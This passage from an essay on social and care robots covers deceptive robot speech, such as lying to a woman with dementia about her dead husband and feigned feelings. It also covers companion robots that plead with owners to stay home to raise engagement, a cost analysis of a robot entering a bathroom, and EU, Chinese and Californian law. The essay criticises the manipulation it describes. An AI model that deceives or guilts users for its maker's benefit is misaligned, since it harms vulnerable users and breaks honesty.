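People found the lie and the feigned soreness about equally deceptive, but on average they approved only of the lie. When the researchers asked how they would justify the lie, 98 people (58%) said it prevented harm or spared Maria's feelings, and ten said nothing could justify it.

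The stories differ in who benefits as well as in the type of deception, so these results don't show that people prefer lies about the world to feigned feelings. The lie protects a sick woman, while the complaint about soreness wins the robot sympathy and leaves a colleague to find someone else to carry the couch. People would probably disapprove of a robot that lied about the world to sell a mattress, and might approve of one that feigned delight at a frightened child's drawing. Researchers would have to vary both the type of deception and its purpose to separate their effects.

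Opinions also varied widely around the averages. Approval of the lie to Maria had a standard deviation of 59 points, so many people must have disapproved. The respondents were 37 years old on average, and few of them are likely to have faced the situation they were judging. When the researchers asked which behaviour they had been thinking of, only 60% to 72% clearly named the intended one, depending on the story.

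Rosero and colleagues conclude that people see hidden abilities as the designers' deception more than the robot's. But when asked who else had been deceptive in the rental story, 111 people named the property's owner or manager, and only 16 named the robot's programmer or creator.

### When a woman asks for her dead husband

Maria's case is probably the strongest one for lying. She cannot remember that her husband, Steven, died three years ago, so a truthful answer when she asks about him may hurt her as though she were hearing the news for the first time. She will then forget it and ask again, so she doesn't keep the knowledge that might help her grieve.

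Another argument for the lie is that people already use kindly untruths in care. Sharkey and Sharkey mention placebos, white lies and the dolls that some care homes give to people with dementia. But they also mention lies told to the dying, which are now uncommon. Kindly untruths can therefore be widespread in care for years before people reject them, so the fact that they are common does not show that they are right.

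A robot's lie can also be riskier than a carer's. A good carer watches Maria's face and changes the answer if it upsets her. A robot might give the same answer twenty times a day, including on a morning when Maria is lucid enough to remember the funeral and realise that the robot is lying. A lie meant to protect her psychological safety could also endanger her physical safety if "home soon" leads her to put a pan on the stove for Steven's dinner or go out in the dark to meet him.

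The story ruled out both ignoring Maria and calling her doctor every time, but the robot could have said, "You're thinking about Steven. How did you two meet?" This is not fully candid, and on Danaher's account, some ways of distracting people with the truth are deception. But it gives Maria no false expectation to act on, and she may enjoy talking about him, so it seems the better first response. If she keeps asking and becomes frantic, a lie may still be kinder than the truth.

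Ideally, Maria would have decided this herself. Sparrow and Sparrow (2006), in *In the Hands of Machines*, propose deliberating with older people to test whether using robots in aged care is ethical. In a case like Maria's, this could mean asking people in the early stages of dementia what they would want a robot to tell them later. They may feel differently by then, but their answers would be better evidence than the approval of strangers in an online survey.

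### Judging deception by its effects

Sorell and Draper put autonomy first in their framework for care robots. As Sharkey and Sharkey describe their view, a robot deceives people only if its makers intend them to take it for a real person or animal, and such deception is wrong only if it serves the deceiver's interests. Paro does not deceive people by this standard.

Sharkey and Sharkey reply that deception doesn't require intention. A moth's camouflage deceives birds without the moth intending it, and someone with dementia can give up her bed for a child's doll although its makers never intended that. They would judge a deception by its likely effects on people and society, especially on the young and older people with cognitive impairments. A robot seal that calms someone may be acceptable, but a robot companion is unacceptable if it leads her to neglect her friends.

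This standard also covers harm to someone who was never deceived. An old woman may know that her robot doesn't love her, but her sons may believe it meets her need for company and so visit her less often.

The drawback is that we need evidence of the effects and have little. Sharkey and Sharkey admit that the risks they describe for children are speculative, because no ethics committee is likely to let researchers replace a child's friends with robots for months.

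*Designing Ethical Social Robots* (van Maris, Zook and colleagues, 2020) provides some evidence on healthy older adults from two retirement villages. It analyses data from 14 residents aged 61 to 90, who each had eight sessions with the humanoid robot Pepper over four weeks. In each session, Pepper talked for five to eight minutes about the wonders of the ancient and modern worlds, while an experimenter secretly prompted it to continue. Ten residents met an emotive Pepper in half their sessions and a neutral one in the other half, while the remaining four met only the neutral version. The emotive version spoke faster and at a higher pitch when "happy", and slowed down and lowered its chin when "sad".

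The ten residents who met both versions gave them similar ratings. But they saw Pepper as more of a social presence than the other four did, which van Maris and colleagues interpret as a sign that some deception may have occurred. This was the only one of 13 measures of acceptance and perception on which the two groups differed significantly over the whole study. If the measures were independent, chance alone would produce at least one such difference nearly half the time. People can also find a robot good company without believing that it has feelings.

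The residents' attachment to Pepper was mostly low to medium and did not grow significantly over the four weeks. Two residents were already highly attached after four sessions and stayed that way. Four said they would miss Pepper, but two of them had scored low on attachment, so those two may have expected to miss the visits more than the robot.

These results are reassuring only for people like the participants, 13 of whom had a partner and did not feel lonely. A lonely widower might react very differently to a robot that asks about his day than the participants did to short talks about the Statue of Zeus. In a later paper on the study, van Maris, Zook and colleagues (2021) conclude that there seem to be no adequate tools for determining the ethical impact of long-term interaction between social robots and older adults. They ask whether researchers should develop such tools before developing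 the robots further.

### Whether "I am only a machine" helps

One proposed remedy is for the robot to keep reminding its owner that it is a machine without feelings. Sharkey and Sharkey doubt this would stop people from becoming attached, and suspect it might spoil the comfort. They offer no experimental evidence for either claim.

Indirect evidence supports the first doubt. Sharkey and Sharkey cite studies in which people grew attached to bomb-disposal robots and vacuum cleaners, which hardly anyone would mistake for living things. Prescott, in *Robots are not just tools*, raises the possibility that a robot can be both a tool and a companion. If so, an owner could accept every reminder that the robot is a machine and still feel close to it.

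The retirement village study is weak evidence for the same conclusion. Three participants agreed that Pepper had been emotionally deceptive, including the two residents who were highly attached to it. All three found the deception acceptable because Pepper would otherwise have been too machinelike. But they had answered the attachment questions before the experimenter explained emotional deception, so we don't know whether the explanation changed their feelings.

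It is therefore unclear whether disclosure reduces attachment, comfort, both or neither. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning people a robot that makes the disclosure daily, only when asked, or never, and then measuring their attachment and loneliness over several months. If daily disclosure reduced unhealthy attachment without making people lonelier, designers would have a good reason to use it.

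In the meantime, a robot should at least answer truthfully when someone sincerely asks whether it has feelings or what it can do, because they may act on the answer. Moxie failed to answer truthfully when it told an owner that the two of them could keep chatting after the shutdown. Constant reminders are harder to justify, because they would annoy a woman who never believed that her robot loved her, and Maria would forget them within minutes.

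### A companion that discourages leaving

A robot might tell a woman leaving for choir practice that it will be lonely without her. Like "I missed you", this feigns a feeling, but it could also benefit the company, which may earn more if she stays at home, talks to the robot for longer and keeps paying her subscription. Danaher suggests asking whose motives the robot's signals really serve. He names this question after Cyrano de Bergerac, who wooed a woman with letters she thought came from another man.

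A lie told for Maria's sake takes away some honesty but may give her some calm. The plea to stay at home has no such benefit for the woman with the coat. It fails on psychological safety because it makes her feel guilty for going out, and over time it may make her more dependent on the robot and cut her off from her friends. It fails on value alignment because it works against her intention to sing and her interest in having friends. It serves only the company's aims, which count only if she shares them.

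People who disagree about whether a robot should say "I missed you" can still agree that it shouldn't plead with a user to stay. Sparrow would object to the false belief and Danaher to the disloyalty. Sorell and Draper would object that the deception benefits the deceiver, and the Sharkeys would object to its effects.

Companies have more reason to exploit attachment as companion robots become a larger business. China Daily's *Calls for ethical home robot boundaries* (2026) reports that the Chinese manufacturer UBTech received more than 13,361 pre-orders for its U1 humanoids, over ten times its sales of full-size humanoids in 2025. The robots' AI model recognises more than 20 emotions with over 90% accuracy. UBTech sells them for "emotional companionship" but says they are "not boyfriends, girlfriends or partners". A robot that recognises sadness can comfort its owner, but it could also offer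 him an expensive upgrade when he is least able to refuse, though China Daily does not report that UBTech's robots do this.

The closest evidence of harm comes from chatbots. The study of flattering chatbots that Ifländer and colleagues cite suggests that a pleasing companion can damage other relationships, but not that a robot's plea would keep anyone at home. An owner might find it ridiculous for a robot to stand between her and the front door, or it might affect her more than text on a phone would.

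Some designs serve both the owner and the company. Sparrow noted in 2002 that robot pets already sulked or demanded attention, because a pet's needs are part of what makes people care about it. A robot cat that asks for stroking may make a withdrawn man feel needed, and also increases the time he spends with it. We can't tell from this behaviour alone whether the company designed it to help him or to increase use.

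It is easier to tell whose benefit the robot is designed for when the owner wants to do something that would reduce the company's income or her use of the robot, such as going out, phoning a friend, switching the robot off or cancelling the subscription. A tester could do each of these things repeatedly and record the robot's response. If it acts sad far more often at these moments than at others, the company has probably designed it to keep her using it. When she leaves for choir, a robot designed for her benefit could wish her a good evening and ask what the choir is singing.

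## How conflicts are decided in design and in law

Only the company gains when a robot pleads with its owner to stay at home, so a designer can rule out such pleas without weighing competing interests. Most conflicts are harder because every option sacrifices something the owner cares about. For example, a robot may hear a thud from the bathroom when its owner is inside and has forbidden it to enter. She may have dropped a shampoo bottle, or she may be badly hurt.

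Suppose the chance that she has fallen badly is 0.2 (all numbers in this example are invented). The robot can wait outside, go in and send video to an operator, or go in with only a depth sensor, which shows her posture but little detail. The harm from injury arises only if she has fallen badly, but the harm to privacy arises either way. Sending video leads to the least harm from injury because an operator can see a wound and tell the ambulance crew what to expect.

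| Action | Injury cost after a serious fall | Injury cost × 0.2 | Privacy cost | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait outside | 100 | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Go in and send video | 5 | 1 | 20 | 21 |
| Go in with a depth sensor | 10 | 2 | 5 | 7 |

### Four ways to choose

A weighted sum scores every harm on one scale, multiplies each score by the harm's probability and by a weight for its importance, and adds the results. The robot takes the action with the lowest total. With equal weights, as in the table, it goes in with the depth sensor. If p is the chance of a serious fall, the total is 10p + 5 for going in with the depth sensor and 100p for waiting, so going in is better once p exceeds 5/90, or about 5.6%.

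This method accounts for how likely and how bad each harm is, but it also lets any benefit offset any harm. If the company subtracted 15 points for the video's value as training data, the video's total would fall from 21 to 6, and the robot would film her.

A fixed order of priority prevents such trades. The robot compares the options on the most important value and considers the next value only to break a tie. With physical safety first, it sends video, which has the lowest injury cost, 1. With privacy first, it waits outside. Exact ties are rare, so the second value hardly ever matters. Even if the chance of a serious fall were one in a thousand, a robot that put physical safety first would still send video, accepting 15 extra points of privacy cost to reduce injury cost by 0.005 points. The designer could treat injury costs within 2 points of each other as tied, which would make the robot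 choose the depth sensor, but choosing that threshold is much like choosing a weight.

Hard constraints remove some options, and the robot chooses among the rest. If no image of an undressed person may leave the house, the robot can't send video, and the depth sensor beats waiting by 7 to 20. A tester can also check such a limit without knowing the woman's preferences. But hard constraints can be dangerous because they don't account for probability. If the designer makes her ban on entering a hard constraint, the robot will stay outside even when a serious fall is 90% likely. Constraints can also contradict each other. If someone is injured in the bathroom, a robot that may never enter it and may never leave an injured person without help has no permitted action, unless it can phone a neighbour who has a key.

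The fourth method is to follow the norms of the setting. A hospital nurse who hears a thud will knock and open the door. At a swimming pool, a visitor who hears a thud from a cubicle would probably call through the door and fetch staff. In the woman's own home, the people who live with her would follow her rule until they had reason to think there was an emergency. The same robot could act differently in all three places without changing how much it values privacy in general.

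### How EgoNormia compares norms

To use the fourth method, a robot has to recognise which norms apply and which matters most. *EgoNormia* tests this with 1,853 multiple-choice questions about 1,077 first-person videos. It sorts norms into seven categories: safety, privacy, proxemics (personal space), politeness, cooperation, coordination, and communication. In one video, a hiking partner is stuck in the mud, and the safety norm of keeping away conflicts with the cooperation norm of helping. The best answer is to get to dry ground first.

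Each question offers five options, one of which is "none". The model has to choose the best action, then the best justification for it, then mark every sensible action. People got both the action and the justification right 92.4% of the time, compared with 53.7% for the best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. Always choosing the same option would score about 25%. These models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may well do better.

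In a sample of 100 questions, more than 70% of the models' errors came from their reasoning about norms, and less than 25% from misperceiving the scene. Among models that scored higher overall, a larger share of the errors came from ranking norms wrongly. A model can therefore learn that privacy and safety both matter in a bathroom well before it can reliably judge which matters more.

When the researchers gave a model similar cases to consult, its performance improved by 10% on new questions and nearly doubled on robotics videos. A household robot could likewise consult cases from its own home, such as earlier thuds and what the woman said afterwards about how the robot had reacted.

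EgoNormia can't settle disputes between people, though. Two people checked every question, and the researchers resolved any disagreement, so each question has one official answer. Medical staff and caregivers have disagreed about filming in a bathroom, and researchers building a benchmark this way would have to count one group's answer as wrong or drop the question.

### Asking through the door

A better option than the three in the table is for the robot to ask the woman whether she is all right, and to go in with the depth sensor only if she calls for help or doesn't answer.

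Suppose she answers 95% of the time when she isn't badly hurt, and that when she is, she either calls for help or stays silent. After a serious fall, the robot goes in at a total cost of 15. Otherwise, it intrudes only one time in twenty, at a cost of 5. The expected cost is

0.2 × 15 + 0.8 × 0.05 × 5 = 3.2

This does less than half as much harm as going straight in. If half of all badly hurt people can't answer, then for every 100 thuds, ten people who are badly hurt and four who aren't would stay silent. Her silence therefore raises the chance of a serious fall from 20% to about 71%.

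Asking helps most when real emergencies are rare. If one thud in a hundred meant a serious fall, the expected harm would be 1 if the robot waited, 5.1 if it went straight in, and 0.4 if it asked first. By asking first, the robot would hardly ever disturb her, but it would still go in when she didn't answer.

Asking takes a few seconds. A robot that strictly put physical safety first would reject even that delay, unless it could ask while rolling towards the door. The woman might also say she is fine when she has broken her hip. If one badly hurt person in ten did so, the expected cost would rise to 4.9, still lower than 7.

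The other methods also support asking her. Asking reveals only what she chooses to say, doesn't break her rule, and is what a considerate person would do first. Unlike the original options, it also lets her decide whether her rule should hold tonight.

### What the invented numbers hide

Nobody can measure privacy in points, so choosing 20 for an unnecessary video is a moral judgement. With an untreated serious fall set at 100 points, it implies that five unnecessary videos are as bad as one such fall. Many people would object to that trade-off if a designer explained it to them, but they would not find it in the robot's settings.

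The figures are also the same for everyone. If this woman rated the depth sensor's intrusion at more than 18 points instead of 5, waiting would be better than going straight in, and an average from other customers would give the wrong answer for her.

The table also has no column for fright or for breaking her rule. Adding 14 points for these to both ways of entering would raise the depth sensor's total to 21, and waiting would then have the lowest total. But lying on the tiles with no help coming is also frightening, so waiting should get points for fright too. A designer can reverse the result just by choosing which harms to include.

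The calculation is still useful if the designer varies the numbers to see when the answer changes. With the harms weighted this way, the depth sensor is better than video whatever the chance of a fall, and better than waiting over a wide range of chances. The estimate of that chance should come from records of what caused earlier thuds. If 19 out of 20 were shampoo bottles, the chance of a fall would be 5%, just below the level at which going straight in makes sense. The designer can then turn the result into a rule the woman can understand and change, such as "ask twice, wait a minute, then go in without the camera".

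### Designs that remove the conflict

Sometimes a designer can avoid the choice. The robot could analyse the depth image on its own computer, delete it, and send the woman's sister a short message saying that someone is on the floor and not answering. Suppose this reduces the privacy harm from 5 to 1. Going in would then be better than waiting if the chance of a serious fall exceeded 1.1%, so the robot could be more cautious about injury without exposing her more.

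On-device processing has limits. No person sees the image, so nobody can check it before her sister drives across town or an ambulance sets out. The manufacturer may still want to send difficult images to a more powerful server, and a later software update could start sending them without any visible change to the robot. Even if the data stays on the robot, the robot still enters a room where she is undressed.

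The other approach is to agree on the exception in advance. When she makes the rule about the bathroom, the robot could ask what it should do if she doesn't answer after a thud. She might allow it to enter after a minute using the depth sensor, and to phone her sister, but never to use the camera. Entering under those conditions would follow her wishes.

People often agree to things they haven't clearly imagined, especially on a setup screen with forty settings. She could rehearse by sitting on the bathroom floor, fully dressed, while the robot waits the full minute and then comes in. She may find the minute too long or the robot more alarming than she expected. The robot should ask her again after the first real alarm and let her change her answer at any time.

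Her agreement doesn't cover a guest who slips in the same bathroom. The robot needs a default for him, and asking through the door is again the best first step. Some conflicts between the robot's duties are easiest to solve with a device that isn't a robot. For example, a cord beside the bath that calls for help would protect both her and the guest without any sensing, provided they can reach it.

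### What the law takes out of the designer's hands

Designers can't choose freely among these methods, because the law already decides some conflicts. Lawmakers use all four methods too. The European Union's AI Act sets hard constraints by banning some practices outright. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, sometimes requires companies to weigh their own interests against a person's. The Machinery Regulation puts protective measures in a fixed order, and the AI Act's ban on inferring emotions depends on the setting.

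| Law | What it mainly protects | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU Machinery Regulation | Physical safety, with some protection from stress | Applies from 20 January 2027 |
| GDPR | Privacy | Has applied since May 2018 |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Security, and through it privacy and physical safety | Reporting duties from 11 September 2026, main requirements from 11 December 2027 |
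| EU AI Act | Freedom from manipulation, among other rights | First bans since February 2025, disclosure duties since August 2026, two more bans since 2 December 2026 |
| EU Toy Safety Regulation | Children's physical and mental health | In force since January 2026, applies from August 2030 |
| China's rules on human-like AI | Psychological safety | In effect since 15 July 2026 |
| California's SB 243 | Psychological safety, especially of minors | In effect since 1 January 2026 |

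### Injury and stress under the Machinery Regulation

The European Union's Machinery Regulation requires manufacturers to eliminate hazards through design where they can, then to add protective measures against the remaining risks, and only then to warn users. A company therefore can't sell a robot with needlessly sharp fingers and rely on a warning in the manual. If the state of the art makes an objective unattainable, the manufacturer must come as close to it as possible.

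Several of the regulation's requirements directly affect social robots. Losing the network connection must not create a hazard, which matters when a remote operator is steering a robot that is holding a pan. The manufacturer must design the robot to cut power to its motors after a normal stop, which would make a two-legged robot fall. But the regulation also allows a stop that keeps the power on for operational reasons, if the robot monitors and maintains the stopped state. An emergency stop must not create additional risks.

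On psychological safety, the manufacturer must eliminate "physical and psychological stress faced by the operator" or reduce it as far as possible. An operator is someone who installs, operates, adjusts, maintains, cleans, repairs or moves the machine. This could include a woman who gives her robot orders, but probably not her visiting grandson. Another clause, on moving parts, also covers psychological stress from interacting with a machine in a shared space. It isn't limited to operators, so it might help the grandson if a swinging arm frightens him. Neither clause seems designed for grief over a robot that stops working, or for a slow withdrawal from friends.

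The wording is still an advance on 2021, when *Redefining Safety in Light of Human-Robot Interaction* reported that designers had no common guidelines for protecting people from psychosocial harm or for checking that the protection was sufficient. The regulation now requires some protection but doesn't specify how much stress is too much. Manufacturers usually rely on technical standards for such details, as they do with ISO 13482 for the physical safety of care robots. CEN-CENELEC's *Signed, sealed, delivered* reports that the European Commission's request for new machinery standards covers psychological stress and cognitive workload. Until those standards provide a test, each manufacturer has to decide what the minimum possible stress is.

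The new regulation applies from 20 January 2027, the date RISE's *How the EU Machinery Regulation will affect your business* still gave in autumn 2026. There is no transition period, according to TÜV NORD's *Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, so the old directive covers only machines that reach the market before that date.

The regulation's coverage of home robots is less certain because it excludes electrical household appliances for domestic use that fall under certain other EU product laws. A manufacturer might argue that a humanoid that folds laundry is a household appliance. A regulator might reply that a 66 kg machine that can fall on a toddler has little in common with ordinary appliances.

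### Data protection and security

Under the GDPR, a company must have a legal basis for using personal data, collect only what it needs for a stated purpose, and delete the data when it no longer needs them. Health data get extra protection, and the company usually needs explicit consent to use them. One exception allows it to use them without consent to protect a person's vital interests when she is physically or legally unable to consent. If the woman in the bathroom can answer, this exception doesn't apply, so the robot's maker has a legal as well as a moral reason to have the robot ask through the door first.

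The GDPR doesn't apply to individuals acting purely in their private or household life, so owners can usually let their own robots recognise their friends. A company that receives the friends' pictures is not exempt. If the robot processes everything locally and the company has no access, the company probably handles far less personal data, which gives it a legal incentive to choose this design.

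The Cyber Resilience Act covers products with digital elements, from software to connected toys. It requires manufacturers to deliver them without known exploitable flaws, limit the data they process, and fix security problems for a support period that is normally at least five years. Manufacturers must also report flaws that attackers are actively exploiting. The Act would address the kind of weakness that let nearby attackers take over a Unitree G1. It wouldn't have kept Moxie talking, because it doesn't require a company to keep a robot's conversation server running.

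### Manipulation, emotions and companionship

The AI Act bans AI systems that use purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour, if this causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. It also bans exploiting weaknesses due to age, disability or social and economic circumstances with the same result. A robot that says "I missed you" almost certainly stays within these limits, but one that pleads with its owner not to leave is harder to classify. If the owner misses one choir practice, that isn't significant harm, but it might be if she stops seeing her friends for a year. A regulator would have to show that the robot's behaviour contributed to this, which would be difficult without records of what it said.

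The Act also bans the use of AI at work or in education to infer emotions from people's faces, voices or other bodily data, except for medical or safety reasons. Elsewhere, emotion recognition is legal but counts as high-risk. A robot may therefore infer sadness from a man's face in his living room, but not in his office.

Since 2 August 2026, companies have also had to make sure that people know they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious. The Act judges what is obvious from the viewpoint of a reasonably well-informed and observant person, so it can be considered obvious that a robot is an AI system even if a woman with dementia takes it for her grandson. According to the law firm Cobalt, lawmakers did not postpone this duty when they postponed other parts of the Act.

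The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which took effect on 27 July, made those postponements. The requirements for high-risk uses on the Act's own list, including emotion recognition, now start on 2 December 2027, and those for high-risk AI in regulated products start on 2 August 2028. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide to the changes, notes that lawmakers withdrew nothing already in force. They added bans on AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent.

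The amendment also changed how the AI Act applies to robots by moving most of the requirements for high-risk AI in machinery out of the Act. The Commission must add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. In 2025, Perlo and colleagues had criticised the overlap between the AI Act and the machinery rules as confusing and tangled.

This simplification may have created a gap. For high-risk AI in machinery, the amended text applies only a few of the AI Act's articles, and the ban on manipulation is not among them. Read literally, the text would exempt a robot from the ban if its whole AI system fell into this category. Lawmakers are unlikely to have intended this. A regulator could still apply the ban by treating the robot's conversation software as a separate system that plays no part in physical safety. This is harder to argue when one model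 controls both the robot's speech and its arms.

The new Toy Safety Regulation extends toy safety to children's mental health, which the older rules hardly addressed. That should force manufacturers to consider whether an AI toy might distress a child or make the child dependent on it. But the regulation doesn't apply until August 2030.

China acted sooner, publishing draft rules at the end of 2025 on addiction and other psychological harms from AI companions and chatbots. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), a think tank, the draft covered AI that communicates and thinks in human-like ways and engages people emotionally. That definition could be read to cover only companions or nearly all chatbots. A companion humanoid like UBTech's U1 seems to fit even the narrow reading.

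Five government departments issued the final rules, according to Science and Technology Daily's *New Rules to Regulate Human-like AI Interactive Services* (2026). Duball's *China's regulation on AI companions takes force* reports that providers are liable if they don't comply. According to the law firm Latham & Watkins, providers must assess a service's safety and report to the provincial authorities before launch, and again when it reaches one million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. UBTech's pre-orders are far below both thresholds, so the assessment before launch matters most for a robot like the U1. Dependence would appear after people have lived with the robot for months, and this assessment happens before then.

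California's SB 243 applies to "companion chatbots". In *SB 243*, Feinstein and Floyd describe these as AI systems that give human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs, for example by sustaining a relationship over many conversations. A robot such as Moxie seems to meet this definition, which depends on what a system does and not on whether it has a body.

The company must have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts that includes referring them to a crisis service. It must tell users it knows to be minors that they are talking to AI, and remind them to take a break at least every three hours (ETO AGORA, *California SB 243 (Companion Chatbots 2025)*). It must also tell the state's Office of Suicide Prevention how many crisis referrals it made, without including personal information (Future of Privacy Forum, *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation*).

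SB 243 settles part of the conflict between confidentiality and reporting. The company must give the user a crisis line's number and report the number of these referrals to the state, but these provisions don't require it to tell a relative or social worker. This protects the user's privacy, but it would not have sent anyone to the 81-year-old in Seoul who told her doll that she wanted to die. A crisis line also offers little to a child who confides that her stepfather hits her and who can't safely call from home.

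California later went further. On 10 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed a set of bills on children's internet use that included limits on chatbot sessions (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*). MLex counts 13 new laws, one of which restricts teenagers' interactions with chatbots (2026, *Calif. restricts chatbots, bans teens from ‘addictive’ social media*). A robot can easily enforce a time limit, but the limit doesn't distinguish between practising conversation and being flattered.

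### Where two laws pull apart

A robot in a European nursing home shares the corridor with caregivers. The Machinery Regulation requires the robot's maker to minimise the stress of people who operate it, and the obvious method is to have the robot detect when a caregiver is tense and back away. But the AI Act forbids using the robot to infer a caregiver's emotions at work from her face or voice, except for medical or safety reasons. The Commission's 2025 guidelines interpret this exception narrowly, so it doesn't cover general monitoring of stress at work. The maker can comply with both laws by making the robot slow, quiet and predictable for everyone, which fits the Machinery Regulation's preference for safer design.

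The Machinery Regulation's cyber security requirements start almost eleven months before the main part of the Cyber Resilience Act, though a connected robot may have to meet both. In January 2026, industry groups asked the European Commission to postpone the machinery requirements. CECIMO's *Joint industry call on cybersecurity and Machinery Regulation* (2026) warned that manufacturers might have to go through compliance twice, and that the relevant standards would not arrive until late 2026. Manufacturers have an interest in delay, but their complaint about the standards is reasonable, since a company can't easily design a robot to meet standards that don't exist yet. Delay would also be risky, because an attacker who takes over a robot can use it to hit someone.

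California's law creates a conflict between protecting children and protecting their data. A company must give minors extra safeguards, such as reminders, only if it knows they are minors. To find out, it may have to collect more data from everyone in the house, by asking for birth dates or estimating ages from faces. A company that avoids finding out collects less data but leaves children without these safeguards. A parent could resolve this by switching on a child setting that stores no birth date.

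The hardest conflict is over record-keeping. For robots whose behaviour changes through learning, the Machinery Regulation requires software-based safety systems to record data on their safety-related decisions and keep it for a year. The GDPR requires companies to keep as little personal data as possible. It does allow a company to process data that it needs to meet a legal obligation, so the dispute is over how much detail the obligation requires. An inspector will want the images behind a robot's mistakes, but a data protection authority may ask the company to justify keeping a year of pictures of a sleeping child.

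Under the regulation, the manufacturer keeps these records only to prove compliance when an authority makes a reasoned request. An injured child's parents could not demand them under that clause. They might be able to get them under the GDPR, which limits what the robot records but also gives people a right to a copy of their personal data.

The manufacturer decides first, when it designs the log and assesses the robot's risks. Then a market surveillance authority checks the machine and a data protection authority checks the data. The AI Act now requires product-safety authorities and those that protect fundamental rights to cooperate closely, but few of the Act's articles still apply to high-risk AI in machinery, and this isn't one of them. If the authorities disagree about a robot's log, the question may go to a national court and then to the EU's Court of Justice, long after the manufacturer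 has had to choose what its robots record.
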